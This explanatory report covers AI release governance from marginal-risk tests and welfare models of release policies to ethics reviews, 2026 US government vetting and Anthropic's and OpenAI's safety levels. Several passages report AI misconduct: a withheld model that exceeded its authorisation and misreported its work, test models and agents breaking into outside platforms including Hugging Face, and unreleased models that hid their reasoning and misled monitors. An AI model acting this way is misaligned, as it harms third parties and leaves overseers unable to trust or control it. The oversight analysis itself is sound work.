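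They propose to judge misuse by marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their test in six steps. For a voice-cloning model, a developer might apply them like this:

1. Specify the threat: a gang phones people, imitates their grandchildren and asks for money.
2. Estimate the existing risk: how often do such calls succeed with a human actor or a commercial cloning service?
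3. Examine existing defences, such as banks that delay unusual transfers.
4. Look for evidence that published weights would make the fraud cheaper, more common or more convincing.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that additional fraud.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to earlier research on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to measure the marginal risk. They also found that researchers who seemed to disagree had often examined different steps of the test. For example, one study might show that a model gives dangerous instructions, while another checks whether a search engine gives them too.

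The test is recommended more often than it is used. Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. They add that a comparison made at release can become outdated, because others may fine-tune the model or find ways around its safeguards. They want developers to repeat the comparison when specified changes occur.

The baseline for marginal risk also changes, because once a developer publishes a model, the next developer can count it among the existing tools. Ten releases could each add little risk but add considerable risk together, which is the slow drip problem again. A developer can reduce this problem by also comparing its model with the tools available at a fixed earlier date.

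The case against openness is more about future models than present ones. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept that openness has brought large net benefits in most software and AI. But they argue that some highly capable models could pose risks extreme enough to outweigh those benefits, and that developers should not publish such models, at least initially. They recommend pursuing the aims of openness in other ways, such as giving outside researchers controlled access. Aviv Ovadya, who had proposed the menu of release options in 2019, co-wrote the paper.

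Both groups could be right about different models. They disagree most over what to do while evidence is lacking. A developer that waits for proof of harm before restricting a model may get that proof only after people have copied the weights. Restricting every model that might be dangerous deprives people of benefits that are already visible, and the developer may never learn whether the danger was real.

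In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for comments on open model weights. OpenAI replied that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars should assess them for catastrophic risks, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. It wanted to exempt cheaper models, because testing could consume much of a small developer's budget. OpenAI also suggested warning the operators of critical infrastructure before a wide release if a model proved dangerous, and compared this to the embargo on a software flaw. That July, the agency advised the government not to restrict open weights yet, but to monitor their risks and prepare to act.

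### Open models after DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through problems at length, along with six smaller models trained to imitate it. The licence let anyone use and alter them. R1 performed well at low cost, so a model's price was a less reliable guide to its abilities than OpenAI had suggested ten months earlier. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that R1 had reduced his company's lead and that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing its technology (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI published two open-weight models that August.

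People who download a model still need the means to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes part of a system available, from access, which also depends on resourcing, technical usability and utility. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed to run a model, and technical usability covers the skills and software needed to work with it. Utility is whether the model's abilities suit the user, including whether it works in the user's language.

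They estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took at least $200,000 worth of processors with compressed weights, or $300,000 without compression. DeepSeek v3, the model behind R1, needed about $256,000 worth, but one of the smaller R1 models could run on a personal computer. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between an open licence and real access, with poorer countries in mind.

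This complicates the gradient, because a closed model can be easier to misuse than an open one. A person with no technical skill can type a request into a free chatbot but cannot set up eight expensive processors to run an open model. However, the chatbot's owner can notice the request and block the account. Users also don't need their own hardware when another company runs the open model and sells access to it.

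The Chinese company Moonshot offered hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, whereas GPT-2's largest version took 264 days to go from announcement to download. But few of the people who can download Kimi K3 can also run it, because it has 2.8 trillion weights and, as Commey notes, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors.

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months in its estimate for 2025. The evidence for longer hacking tasks comes from a handful of simulated networks, and the lag may differ in biology or persuasion. Still, the estimate suggests that a developer who withholds the weights of a model with hacking skills may delay comparable public weights by only months.

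Defenders sometimes need a model they control. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's staff wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Commercial hosted models refused requests that contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the analysis by running GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Commey cautions that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen. Hosts could also solve the problem by giving identified responders emergency access, similar to the trusted-access programmes that developers built in 2025 and 2026.

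National rules have limited influence on the spread of open weights. The American government has supported open-weight models since its July 2025 AI Action Plan, and it restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Those restrictions may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they cannot recall weights that Chinese companies have already published. China's rules for public AI services cannot recall copies held abroad.

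### Whom withholding delays

Commey's model of how fast attackers and defenders find substitutes for a withheld model also ranks release policies by their value to society.

This model of a release decision has three groups besides the developer: skilled attackers, who can steal, build or buy a substitute; casual attackers, who mostly misuse whatever is easy to get; and defenders, who are spread across many organisations. The developer chooses one of four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, or open weights with few restrictions. Skilled attackers can remove the safeguards from open weights, but casual attackers may not bother.

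The welfare of a policy is the sum over time of *e*^(−*ρt*) × (*b* − *H*), minus *I*. Here *b* is the benefit from access, *H* is the harm, and *I* is a one-time loss, which for published weights includes the loss from being unable to recall them. The factor *e*^(−*ρt*) gives later effects less weight. Commey sets *ρ* at 0.35, so an effect one year away counts for about 70 per cent of an immediate one. Harm grows at an increasing rate as skilled attackers pull ahead of defenders, and casual misuse adds to it.

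In the baseline case, skilled attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43 years. Controlled access therefore gives skilled attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders. Release is still not the better policy, because it also helps casual attackers and cannot be undone.

A simplified version, in which harm is proportional to capability, gives the conditions under which release is better than controlled access. Control achieves less as attackers find substitutes faster. Let *θ* be the disadvantage of release if attackers never find a substitute, divided by the amount this disadvantage would shrink if they found one immediately. If *θ* is between 0 and 1, release is better when attackers' rate of finding substitutes exceeds *ρ* × *θ* / (1 − *θ*). If *θ* is 0.6, the threshold is about 0.53 per year, or an average wait of 1.9 years for a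 substitute. If *θ* is 1 or more, perhaps because casual misuse is severe, control is better however quickly skilled attackers find substitutes.

Early access for defenders helps only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate *μ*, attackers find substitutes at rate *λ* and the early period lasts *τ* years, the probability of success is:

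*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, and an unlimited one does hardly better. At the baseline rates, where defenders need about five months, an unlimited head start succeeds 72 per cent of the time. Kimi K3's weights followed its hosted access by eleven days, and a head start of that length succeeds about 7 per cent of the time. Speeding up defenders can therefore help more than extending the delay.

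Commey compared the policies in the baseline case and in 2,048 other combinations of thirteen inputs. Welfare is in arbitrary units, and a less negative number is better.

| Policy | Baseline welfare | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
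| Open weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

In the baseline case, the first two policies are nearly tied and the best head start is 1.72 years, but Commey capped head starts at two years and warns against treating the figure as a recommendation. The large gap between the two kinds of open weights suggests that removable safeguards can still be worth having if they deter enough casual misuse and don't hinder defenders much.

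Casual misuse affects the ranking more than skilled attackers do. The share of combinations in which controlled access is best rises from 2.5 per cent in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse to 38.2 per cent in the highest. For skilled attackers, the share falls from 25.3 per cent in the slowest quarter to 12.9 per cent in the fastest. The assumed benefits of openness also strongly affect the ranking. These shares should not be read as probabilities that a policy is right.

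A company may also prefer a release policy that isn't the best one for society. Controlled access brings in subscriptions even when it protects nobody. Open release can win users and weaken competitors while the harm from misuse falls on other people.

Several of the calculation's assumptions fit the history of releases poorly. One is that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently and at constant rates, but LLaMA's leak gave both sides the same weights at once. Another is that an actor has either an adequate substitute or nothing, although a weaker open model may do part of the job. The calculation also assumes that the developer always keeps to its timetable and that selected defenders never leak the model. Stability AI and Meta both lost control of their timetables after giving weights to selected recipients, so the calculation probably understates the risk of early access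 when defenders receive the weights themselves.

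## 2020 to 2026: review of releases by people outside the project

A developer usually decides alone whether to host a model or publish its weights, whereas an institutional review board (IRB) must approve much of the research on human subjects before it starts. Since 2020, conferences, Stanford University and the US government have given outsiders a similar role in AI. These reviewers all had to consider what other people might do with the results, which American IRBs are not supposed to consider.

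### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required a statement of broader impact with every paper. Authors had to discuss both good and bad outcomes (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021, *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*). The statement did not count towards the page limit.

Many authors treated the statement as a chore. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference. The majority spent less than two hours on the statement, and the survey found "nonchalance" towards it. Two hours is probably too little for a paper that introduces a new way to impersonate people, though it may be enough for one that makes a known method slightly faster.

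The term "broader impacts" also caused confusion, as Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recounts. The US National Science Foundation uses it to mean the benefits that grant applicants promise, so some authors described how their work would help society. Others thought the conference wanted only the harms. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues observe in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) that grant applicants have little incentive to mention harms, because funders' criteria tend to focus on public benefit.

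Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements and sorted them by subject, from privacy to the environment, and by how specific and certain they were. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 so that researchers could compare them by field, country and type of employer. A statement can show what its authors thought of, but not whether writing it changed their research.

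### Whether an ethics flag changes the research

NeurIPS introduced a checklist and ethics guidelines in 2021. That year it attached ethical conditions to its acceptance of several papers and rejected one on ethical grounds. Other conferences let reviewers tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after reviewers flag a paper at ICLR, which publishes all submissions and their reviews, even for papers it rejects.

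The team found 2,498 flagged ICLR submissions. The annual number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Across all years, 1,857 of the submissions were rejected or withdrawn. The team matched 446 of these to later public versions and compared the two versions of each paper.

| What had changed in response to the concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 |
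| Both methods and procedures | 57 |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 |
| Mainly methods, such as data or tests | 5 |

In 83 per cent of cases, the authors left the flagged part of the research unchanged. In the rest, they made real changes, such as removing information that identified people or adding safety tests.

This figure misses some of a flag's possible effects because it leaves out authors whose flagged papers ICLR accepted and, as Nishi and colleagues acknowledge, authors who abandoned a project because of the flag. Some reviewers may also have flagged papers wrongly, in which case the authors were right to change nothing.

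The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so the next conference's reviewers might easily miss it. The team invited 25 authors to interviews and three accepted. One of them said that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers".

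Scientists whose IRB refuses a study cannot simply run it at the same institution, but researchers whose paper is rejected can submit it to another conference without mentioning the earlier objection. Nishi and colleagues therefore want authors to disclose earlier objections in confidence when they resubmit. They also suggest an early ethics review, while authors can still change how they collect data.

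### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford already had a review at that early stage, the Ethics and Society Review, which makes grants conditional on a discussion of the project's effects on society. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who designed and ran the review, describe its first year in *ESR*.

An AI institute at the university chooses the proposals it wants to fund but does not release the money until the ethics review is complete. Applicants write at least a page on the risks their projects pose to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. Early applicants tended to name a risk and argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began requiring applicants to explain what they would do about the risks they named.

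At least two professors read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the hardest cases. The panel then recommends funding or asks the researchers to respond. It can recommend against a grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response from all the large projects and 10 of the small ones. It supported all 41, which may mean that the discussions solved the problems or that the panel was reluctant to refuse colleagues.

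One team planned to develop a noninvasive way to measure stress at work. The researchers recognised that oppressive employers and governments might use it for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. After a meeting and another exchange, the team agreed to explain the privacy protections in every paper, so that anyone who built on the work would learn about them. That might influence a conscientious company, but it would not stop a government from using the technology for surveillance.

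Another team was developing models to interpret satellite images for environmental research. It made the marginal-risk argument that its work added little risk because authoritarian states could already build such models for surveillance. The panel replied that the team was assuming abusers would prefer other data and models, and suggested gathering evidence on how people in each area were already being watched. It recommended the grant without requiring the team to respond first.

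Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects, and 23 replied. Of these, 58 per cent said the review had influenced their project's design, and all 23 were willing to go through it again. In interviews covering 15 projects, four researchers could name a concrete change. One team had changed its main research question to put privacy first. Another researcher said it was too late to act on the panel's advice because the data had already been collected.

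These results are encouraging but weak. They rely on researchers' own accounts, a third of the project leaders did not reply, and a few participants had applied to this programme because it included the review. Nobody measured how the researchers would have designed their projects without the review.

After five years, the programme had reviewed more than 160 proposals, covering over $67 million in research funds, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. The panel considers the harms to society that an IRB leaves out, but teams funded from elsewhere can avoid it. It also reviews research plans, so it cannot test what a finished model can do.

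### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

Partnership on AI published six recommendations in May 2021, focused mostly on the publication stage. It asked researchers to report more about their work and to discuss its consequences routinely. It asked research leaders to review those consequences earlier and to commend people who identify harms. It asked conferences and journals to judge how seriously a paper deals with its consequences, and to set up a separate process to decide whether the paper is too risky to publish.

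If reviewers reject papers because of the dangers their authors admit, authors will admit fewer dangers. Partnership on AI therefore wanted ordinary reviewers to reward a thorough discussion of the dangers, and a separate panel from several fields to assess the risk. The panel could suggest redacting part of a paper, releasing a model in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

Authors would also report how much computing power they used. This helps others reproduce the work and gives a reviewer some idea of how many groups could afford to copy it. In GPT-2's case, critics made such estimates themselves.

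Partnership on AI considered IRBs as a model but thought they were a poor fit, partly because companies fund so much AI research and partly because IRBs focus on research participants. It asked the field to explore an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which had advised on the two H5N1 papers, but noted that a board in one country cannot oversee a worldwide field. The biosecurity board had also reversed its advice to redact the papers, so nobody learned whether the journals would have followed the original advice.

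Partnership on AI also warned that its own proposals could fail. Researchers might resent a slow or arbitrary process and treat it as a formality. A careful review that missed something important could be worse than none if everyone then assumed the work was safe.

### What outside reviewers need to see

Reviewing a model, unlike reviewing a paper, requires testing it. Before a release, companies increasingly ask outside evaluators to look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a biological weapon. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators often see too little of the model and have too little time, and proposes three levels of access.

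| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | Time | When it may be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Enter prompts, read the model's reasoning, turn off safety filters and test a version not trained to refuse | Its instructions to the model, the dangerous subjects in the training data and its safety measures | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
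| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model and see the probability of each possible next token | Also how it ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | Also examine and change the model's internal calculations | Also full test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Very large gains, or a release that depends on the results |

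If a model refuses to tell an evaluator how to grow a dangerous virus, it may lack the knowledge, or safety training may have taught it not to answer. At AL1 the evaluator can put the same question to a version without that training. At AL2 she can fine-tune the model to draw out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, which is especially useful if the developer plans to publish the weights.

Evaluators with deeper access could leak a way around a model's safeguards or use token probabilities to work out details of its design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and interfaces that keep the weights on the companies' servers. Keeping the weights there matters most, because the weights of both Stable Diffusion and LLaMA leaked after their developers gave them to selected researchers.

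The 20-day figure comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign. The code calls for "appropriate" access without fully explaining what that means, and the three levels are one interpretation. Actual reviews have been much shorter. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, less than even the lowest level requires. No company appears to have given outsiders AL3 access to a closed model, though Charnock and colleagues could judge only from what companies and evaluators had published.

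Unlike an IRB, outside evaluators depend on the company for access. They can report a danger, but the company decides what to do about it.

### Government vetting in 2026

In June 2026 the US government began to intervene directly in releases. The June dates in this table come from the Associated Press report *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

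| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early June | President Trump signs an executive order under which the government can vet the most advanced models for national security risks, for up to 30 days before release; developers take part voluntarily |
| About 12 June | Anthropic takes its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a directive that bars foreign nationals from using them |
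| 24 June | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discusses the release of GPT-5.6 Sol with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits Sol to about 20 customers whom the administration has approved; hours later, Anthropic announces that it may restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers |
| July | OpenAI releases Sol to the public |

The government was worried about hacking. Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws, and that criminals could use it to attack important networks. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic had alarmed Washington but accepted "some truth" in the warning.

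OpenAI complied but said that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, and called the restriction a temporary step towards wider access. OpenAI considered Sol better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and below OpenAI's own risk threshold. But it also acknowledged that the model might create unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and gave this as a reason to release it in phases. Its objection was therefore mainly to the government choosing the customers.

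Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that officials were deciding company by company, with no law or process behind their decisions. The administration approved Sol's first customers before the order's framework was finished, so developers could not know what standard they had to meet.

Alex Stamos, a security specialist at an AI security company, disputed the danger. He had reviewed Amazon's analysis of Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. If he was right, taking Fable 5 offline deprived its users of a tool but did little to hinder attackers. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider and has a commercial interest in Anthropic's products, so an independent test would have been better evidence.

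Anthropic had presented Fable 5 as a safer version of Mythos 5, yet on 26 June only Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, became available again. This makes more sense if the government was concerned with who would use each model, since Mythos 5 returned to a few selected defenders, while Fable 5 was meant for general users.

The directive worked only because Anthropic hosted both models and had not published their weights.

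The government does not depend on sales of these models, but it was not neutral. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic had sued. An IRB member in a similar dispute would have to withdraw from the decision. The dispute does not prove that the directive was retaliation, and the administration also restricted OpenAI's model.

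By autumn, the emphasis had moved back to oversight by the companies themselves. The heads of leading AI companies met at the White House and promised to "self-police" their work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*.

### OpenAI's own veto

In late September OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, without any public order to do so. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at reporting to users what kind of work it had done (Bloomberg, 2026). An AI agent that exceeds its authority might change files that its user had told it to leave alone, and a misleading report could hide the change.

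OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable models after test versions accessed other organisations' platforms online. It resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. An institutional review board can similarly suspend a study and require changes, but in this case the researchers' own employer made the decision.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after it dropped the earlier version. According to Bloomberg, the model follows directions more closely when it makes slides and spreadsheets, and OpenAI says it outperformed Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work. The launch came days before Anthropic's initial public offering, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

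A company's decision to withhold a model is more credible than its decision to release one, because withholding usually costs it sales. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to approve GPT-6.2 Astra, so outsiders can learn less from that approval than from its refusal to approve GPT-6.1. Even the refusal may have had a commercial motive, since a model that ignores instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one.

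### How the arrangements compare with an IRB

| Arrangement | Independence from the developer | Published criteria | Timing | Appeal | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRB | Partial: the institution often runs it, but members with a conflict cannot vote | Federal rules | Before the research and during it | Written reasons and a chance to respond | Can refuse, suspend or end a study |
| Conference ethics review | Yes | Guidelines | After most of the work | Authors reply to reviewers | Can reject a paper, which may appear elsewhere |
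| Stanford's review | Colleagues from outside the team | Set questions, but no fixed standard | Before funding | Further discussion | Can only advise the funder |
| Outside evaluators | Partial: the company controls access | Depends on the evaluator | Shortly before release | No binding decision to appeal | None |
| US government, June 2026 | Yes, but open to political pressure | Framework unfinished | Before Sol's release; after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Negotiation with officials | Strong in practice over hosted models |
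| OpenAI's own veto | None | The company's own thresholds | Before release | Management can change its mind | Complete until the weights are public |

In June 2026 the government had more power over releases than any other outside reviewer, but its rules were the least settled. Conferences and Stanford had clearer procedures but could not prevent a release. An IRB has both clear procedures and the power to refuse approval, because federal rules and funding conditions support it. A government could give a review of AI models the same features, including written reasons for a refusal.

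An IRB's slow pace would be harder to copy, because others could publish an equally capable open-weight model during a wait of many months, like those in the study of veterans' clinics. The executive order's 30-day limit avoids this problem and still leaves time for the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues consider a minimum, provided evaluators get access immediately.

### Models that stay inside the company

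In late November Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* summarises the report, which drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that some models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, and that in some tests staff had found the models difficult or even impossible to control.

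According to Tom's Hardware, employees disagreed about whether to release such models or keep them for internal use, and some wanted development to stop. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety. These claims come from people with direct knowledge, but outsiders cannot check them without the test results or the names of the models.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold a model back even if doing so hurt the company, but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A model that employees use to write code or run experiments can already act on the company's systems, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, before any release.

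The executive order's vetting period is tied to public release, and conferences review only what authors submit, so a company can train a model and use it internally for months before either kind of review applies. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, responded to the Axios report by calling for more oversight of the laboratories and for the public to hear from the employees directly.

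## 2023 to 2026: AI safety levels modelled on biosafety

Some developers have written rules that apply before a model is released. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set conditions for training and storing a model as well as for releasing it. Anthropic (2023) sorted these conditions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it "modeled loosely" on the American biosafety levels, the four grades of laboratory containment.

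The policy covers only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It counts only harm that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model.

### How a capability triggers protection

As in biosafety, each level covers a greater danger than the one below and adds further precautions. Anthropic described each level as an if-then rule. If a model has certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not release it or train a stronger one until certain protections are in place.

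There are two sets of protections. Deployment measures address the risks from people using the model, including the company's own staff. Containment measures address the risks of having the model at all, since someone could steal the weights or the model could escape control during internal use.

| Level | What the model can do | Containment measures | Deployment measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe; a chess program, for example | None | None |
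| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but is too unreliable to help much or adds little to a search engine | Security against opportunistic thieves; tests for signs of level 3 | Rules of use, training to refuse harmful requests, ways to report problems |
| ASL-3 | Substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse, or has a limited ability to act autonomously | Security that would probably stop non-state attackers and make theft expensive for states | Attempts by experts to defeat the safeguards, automatic detection of misuse, controls on internal use |
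| ASL-4 and above | Left undefined in 2023 | | |

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if tests during training showed that a model was approaching level 3, the company had to have the level 3 containment measures ready before the model reached that level and the deployment measures ready before release. If either set of measures was not ready in time, Anthropic had to pause training or delay the release.

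A model also counted as level 3 if someone could raise it to that level with extra work costing less than 1 per cent of its training cost. The rule is sensible because a thief could fine-tune a stolen model.

Anthropic measured the added risk against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models from this baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which each developer cites the last release to justify its own.

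### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI published its own scale, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Since a revision in April 2025, it has had two main levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is close to Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe.

OpenAI grades a model separately for biology and chemistry, for hacking, and for the ability to improve AI itself, so a model can be High in biology and below High in hacking. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development if the model is Critical.

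The 2025 revision also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the decision. The clause still gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's standards, which Anthropic had tried to prevent in 2023.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might be Critical in hacking. OpenAI began rewriting the framework that month. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

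### RAND's five levels of security for weights

A developer that withholds its weights has to stop people from stealing them. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels (SLs) in *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND defined each level by the kind of attacker its defences should probably withstand, and illustrated each kind with a rough budget.

| Level | Attacker | Illustrative resources |
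|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | States with strong hacking programmes, in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

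RAND thought that no developer could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

RAND's scale is closer to biosecurity, which protects dangerous material from thieves, than to biosafety. A computer system's level also depends on attackers' tools, so it can drop from SL3 to SL2 when those tools improve, even if the system hasn't changed, whereas a filter that traps a bacterium today will trap the same bacterium next year. AI models that find software flaws make such drops more likely.

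Security levels matter only for hosted models, and for the period before a developer decides whether to publish the weights.

### Level 3 for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released all its models under level 2 until 22 May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 under level 3. It had not established that the model needed level 3, but its policy also required that level when the company could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic also wanted to practise the new measures before they became essential. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing while its previous model was still below the threshold.

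The new deployment measures covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Separate programs called classifiers checked users' messages and the model's replies, and blocked a narrow class of dangerous material. Anthropic focused on blocking long, connected assistance that people could not get without a language model, and did not try to block single facts that are easy to look up. It paid outsiders who found ways past the classifiers. It acknowledged that the classifiers might sometimes block legitimate questions.

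Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One required two people to authorise access to them. Another limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the files are large, this limit makes copying them slow and gives the security team time to notice a theft. If, hypothetically, the weights filled one terabyte and outgoing traffic were limited to 10 megabits per second, copying them out would take more than nine days.

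Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the level 3 security standard. The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers the standard had to protect against. According to Anthropic's record of revisions, the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insiders a state had compromised. The standard therefore didn't cover every attacker in RAND's SL3.

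Anthropic lowered the standard it had to meet days before that standard took effect, although a company may reasonably admit which attackers it cannot yet stop. An American biosafety committee would generally have needed approval from the National Institutes of Health to make a similar change. Anthropic needed no outside permission because such policies were voluntary and the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced models, as the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025) pointed out.

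### What the February 2026 rewrite kept and dropped

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed much of the policy but kept the idea that certain capabilities call for stronger protection. It also kept the level 3 measures already in use and the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy.

| Question | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What must protect a more dangerous future model? | A list of controls for each level, written before the company trains models of the level below | A strong argument that the risk is low, which Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to provide alone |
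| What if the protections are not ready? | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Do other companies' models count? | Not in the baseline for risk | They can, if Anthropic explains how and its board and a separate trust approve |
| What does the public learn? | A description of each significant new model | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

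Anthropic made the change because the total risk depends on what several developers do. If one paused while others continued, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that had paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. In the first, Anthropic clearly leads and no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, all the relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The policy requires no delay in the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless. A later revision clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it chooses.

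Anthropic's recommendations differ most clearly from its promises for models that could help an expert team create a new biological weapon. According to its policy, the industry would probably need security at about SL4 for these models. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as those of its AI safety level 3, which it designed mainly against non-state attackers.

Anthropic's argument about competition has some merit. Withholding GPT-2 achieved less once other groups published similar models, and a pause by one company could fail in the same way. But the argument also benefits a company that wants to keep selling its models, and only the company judges whether the conditions for a delay exist.

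By July 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which defines more precisely when AI research has become automated. The threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. The second test is demanding because progress compounds. If better methods and more computing power normally make training 9 times as effective in a given period, doubling the rate would make it 81 times (9 × 9) as effective in the same period.

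In November 2026 Anthropic told investors to treat this threshold as reached, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which cites a report by Gizmodo. In a filing eight days earlier, the company had said only that it might be approaching the threshold. An expected acceleration is enough to meet the threshold, so treating it as reached doesn't mean that a model was already improving itself without people.

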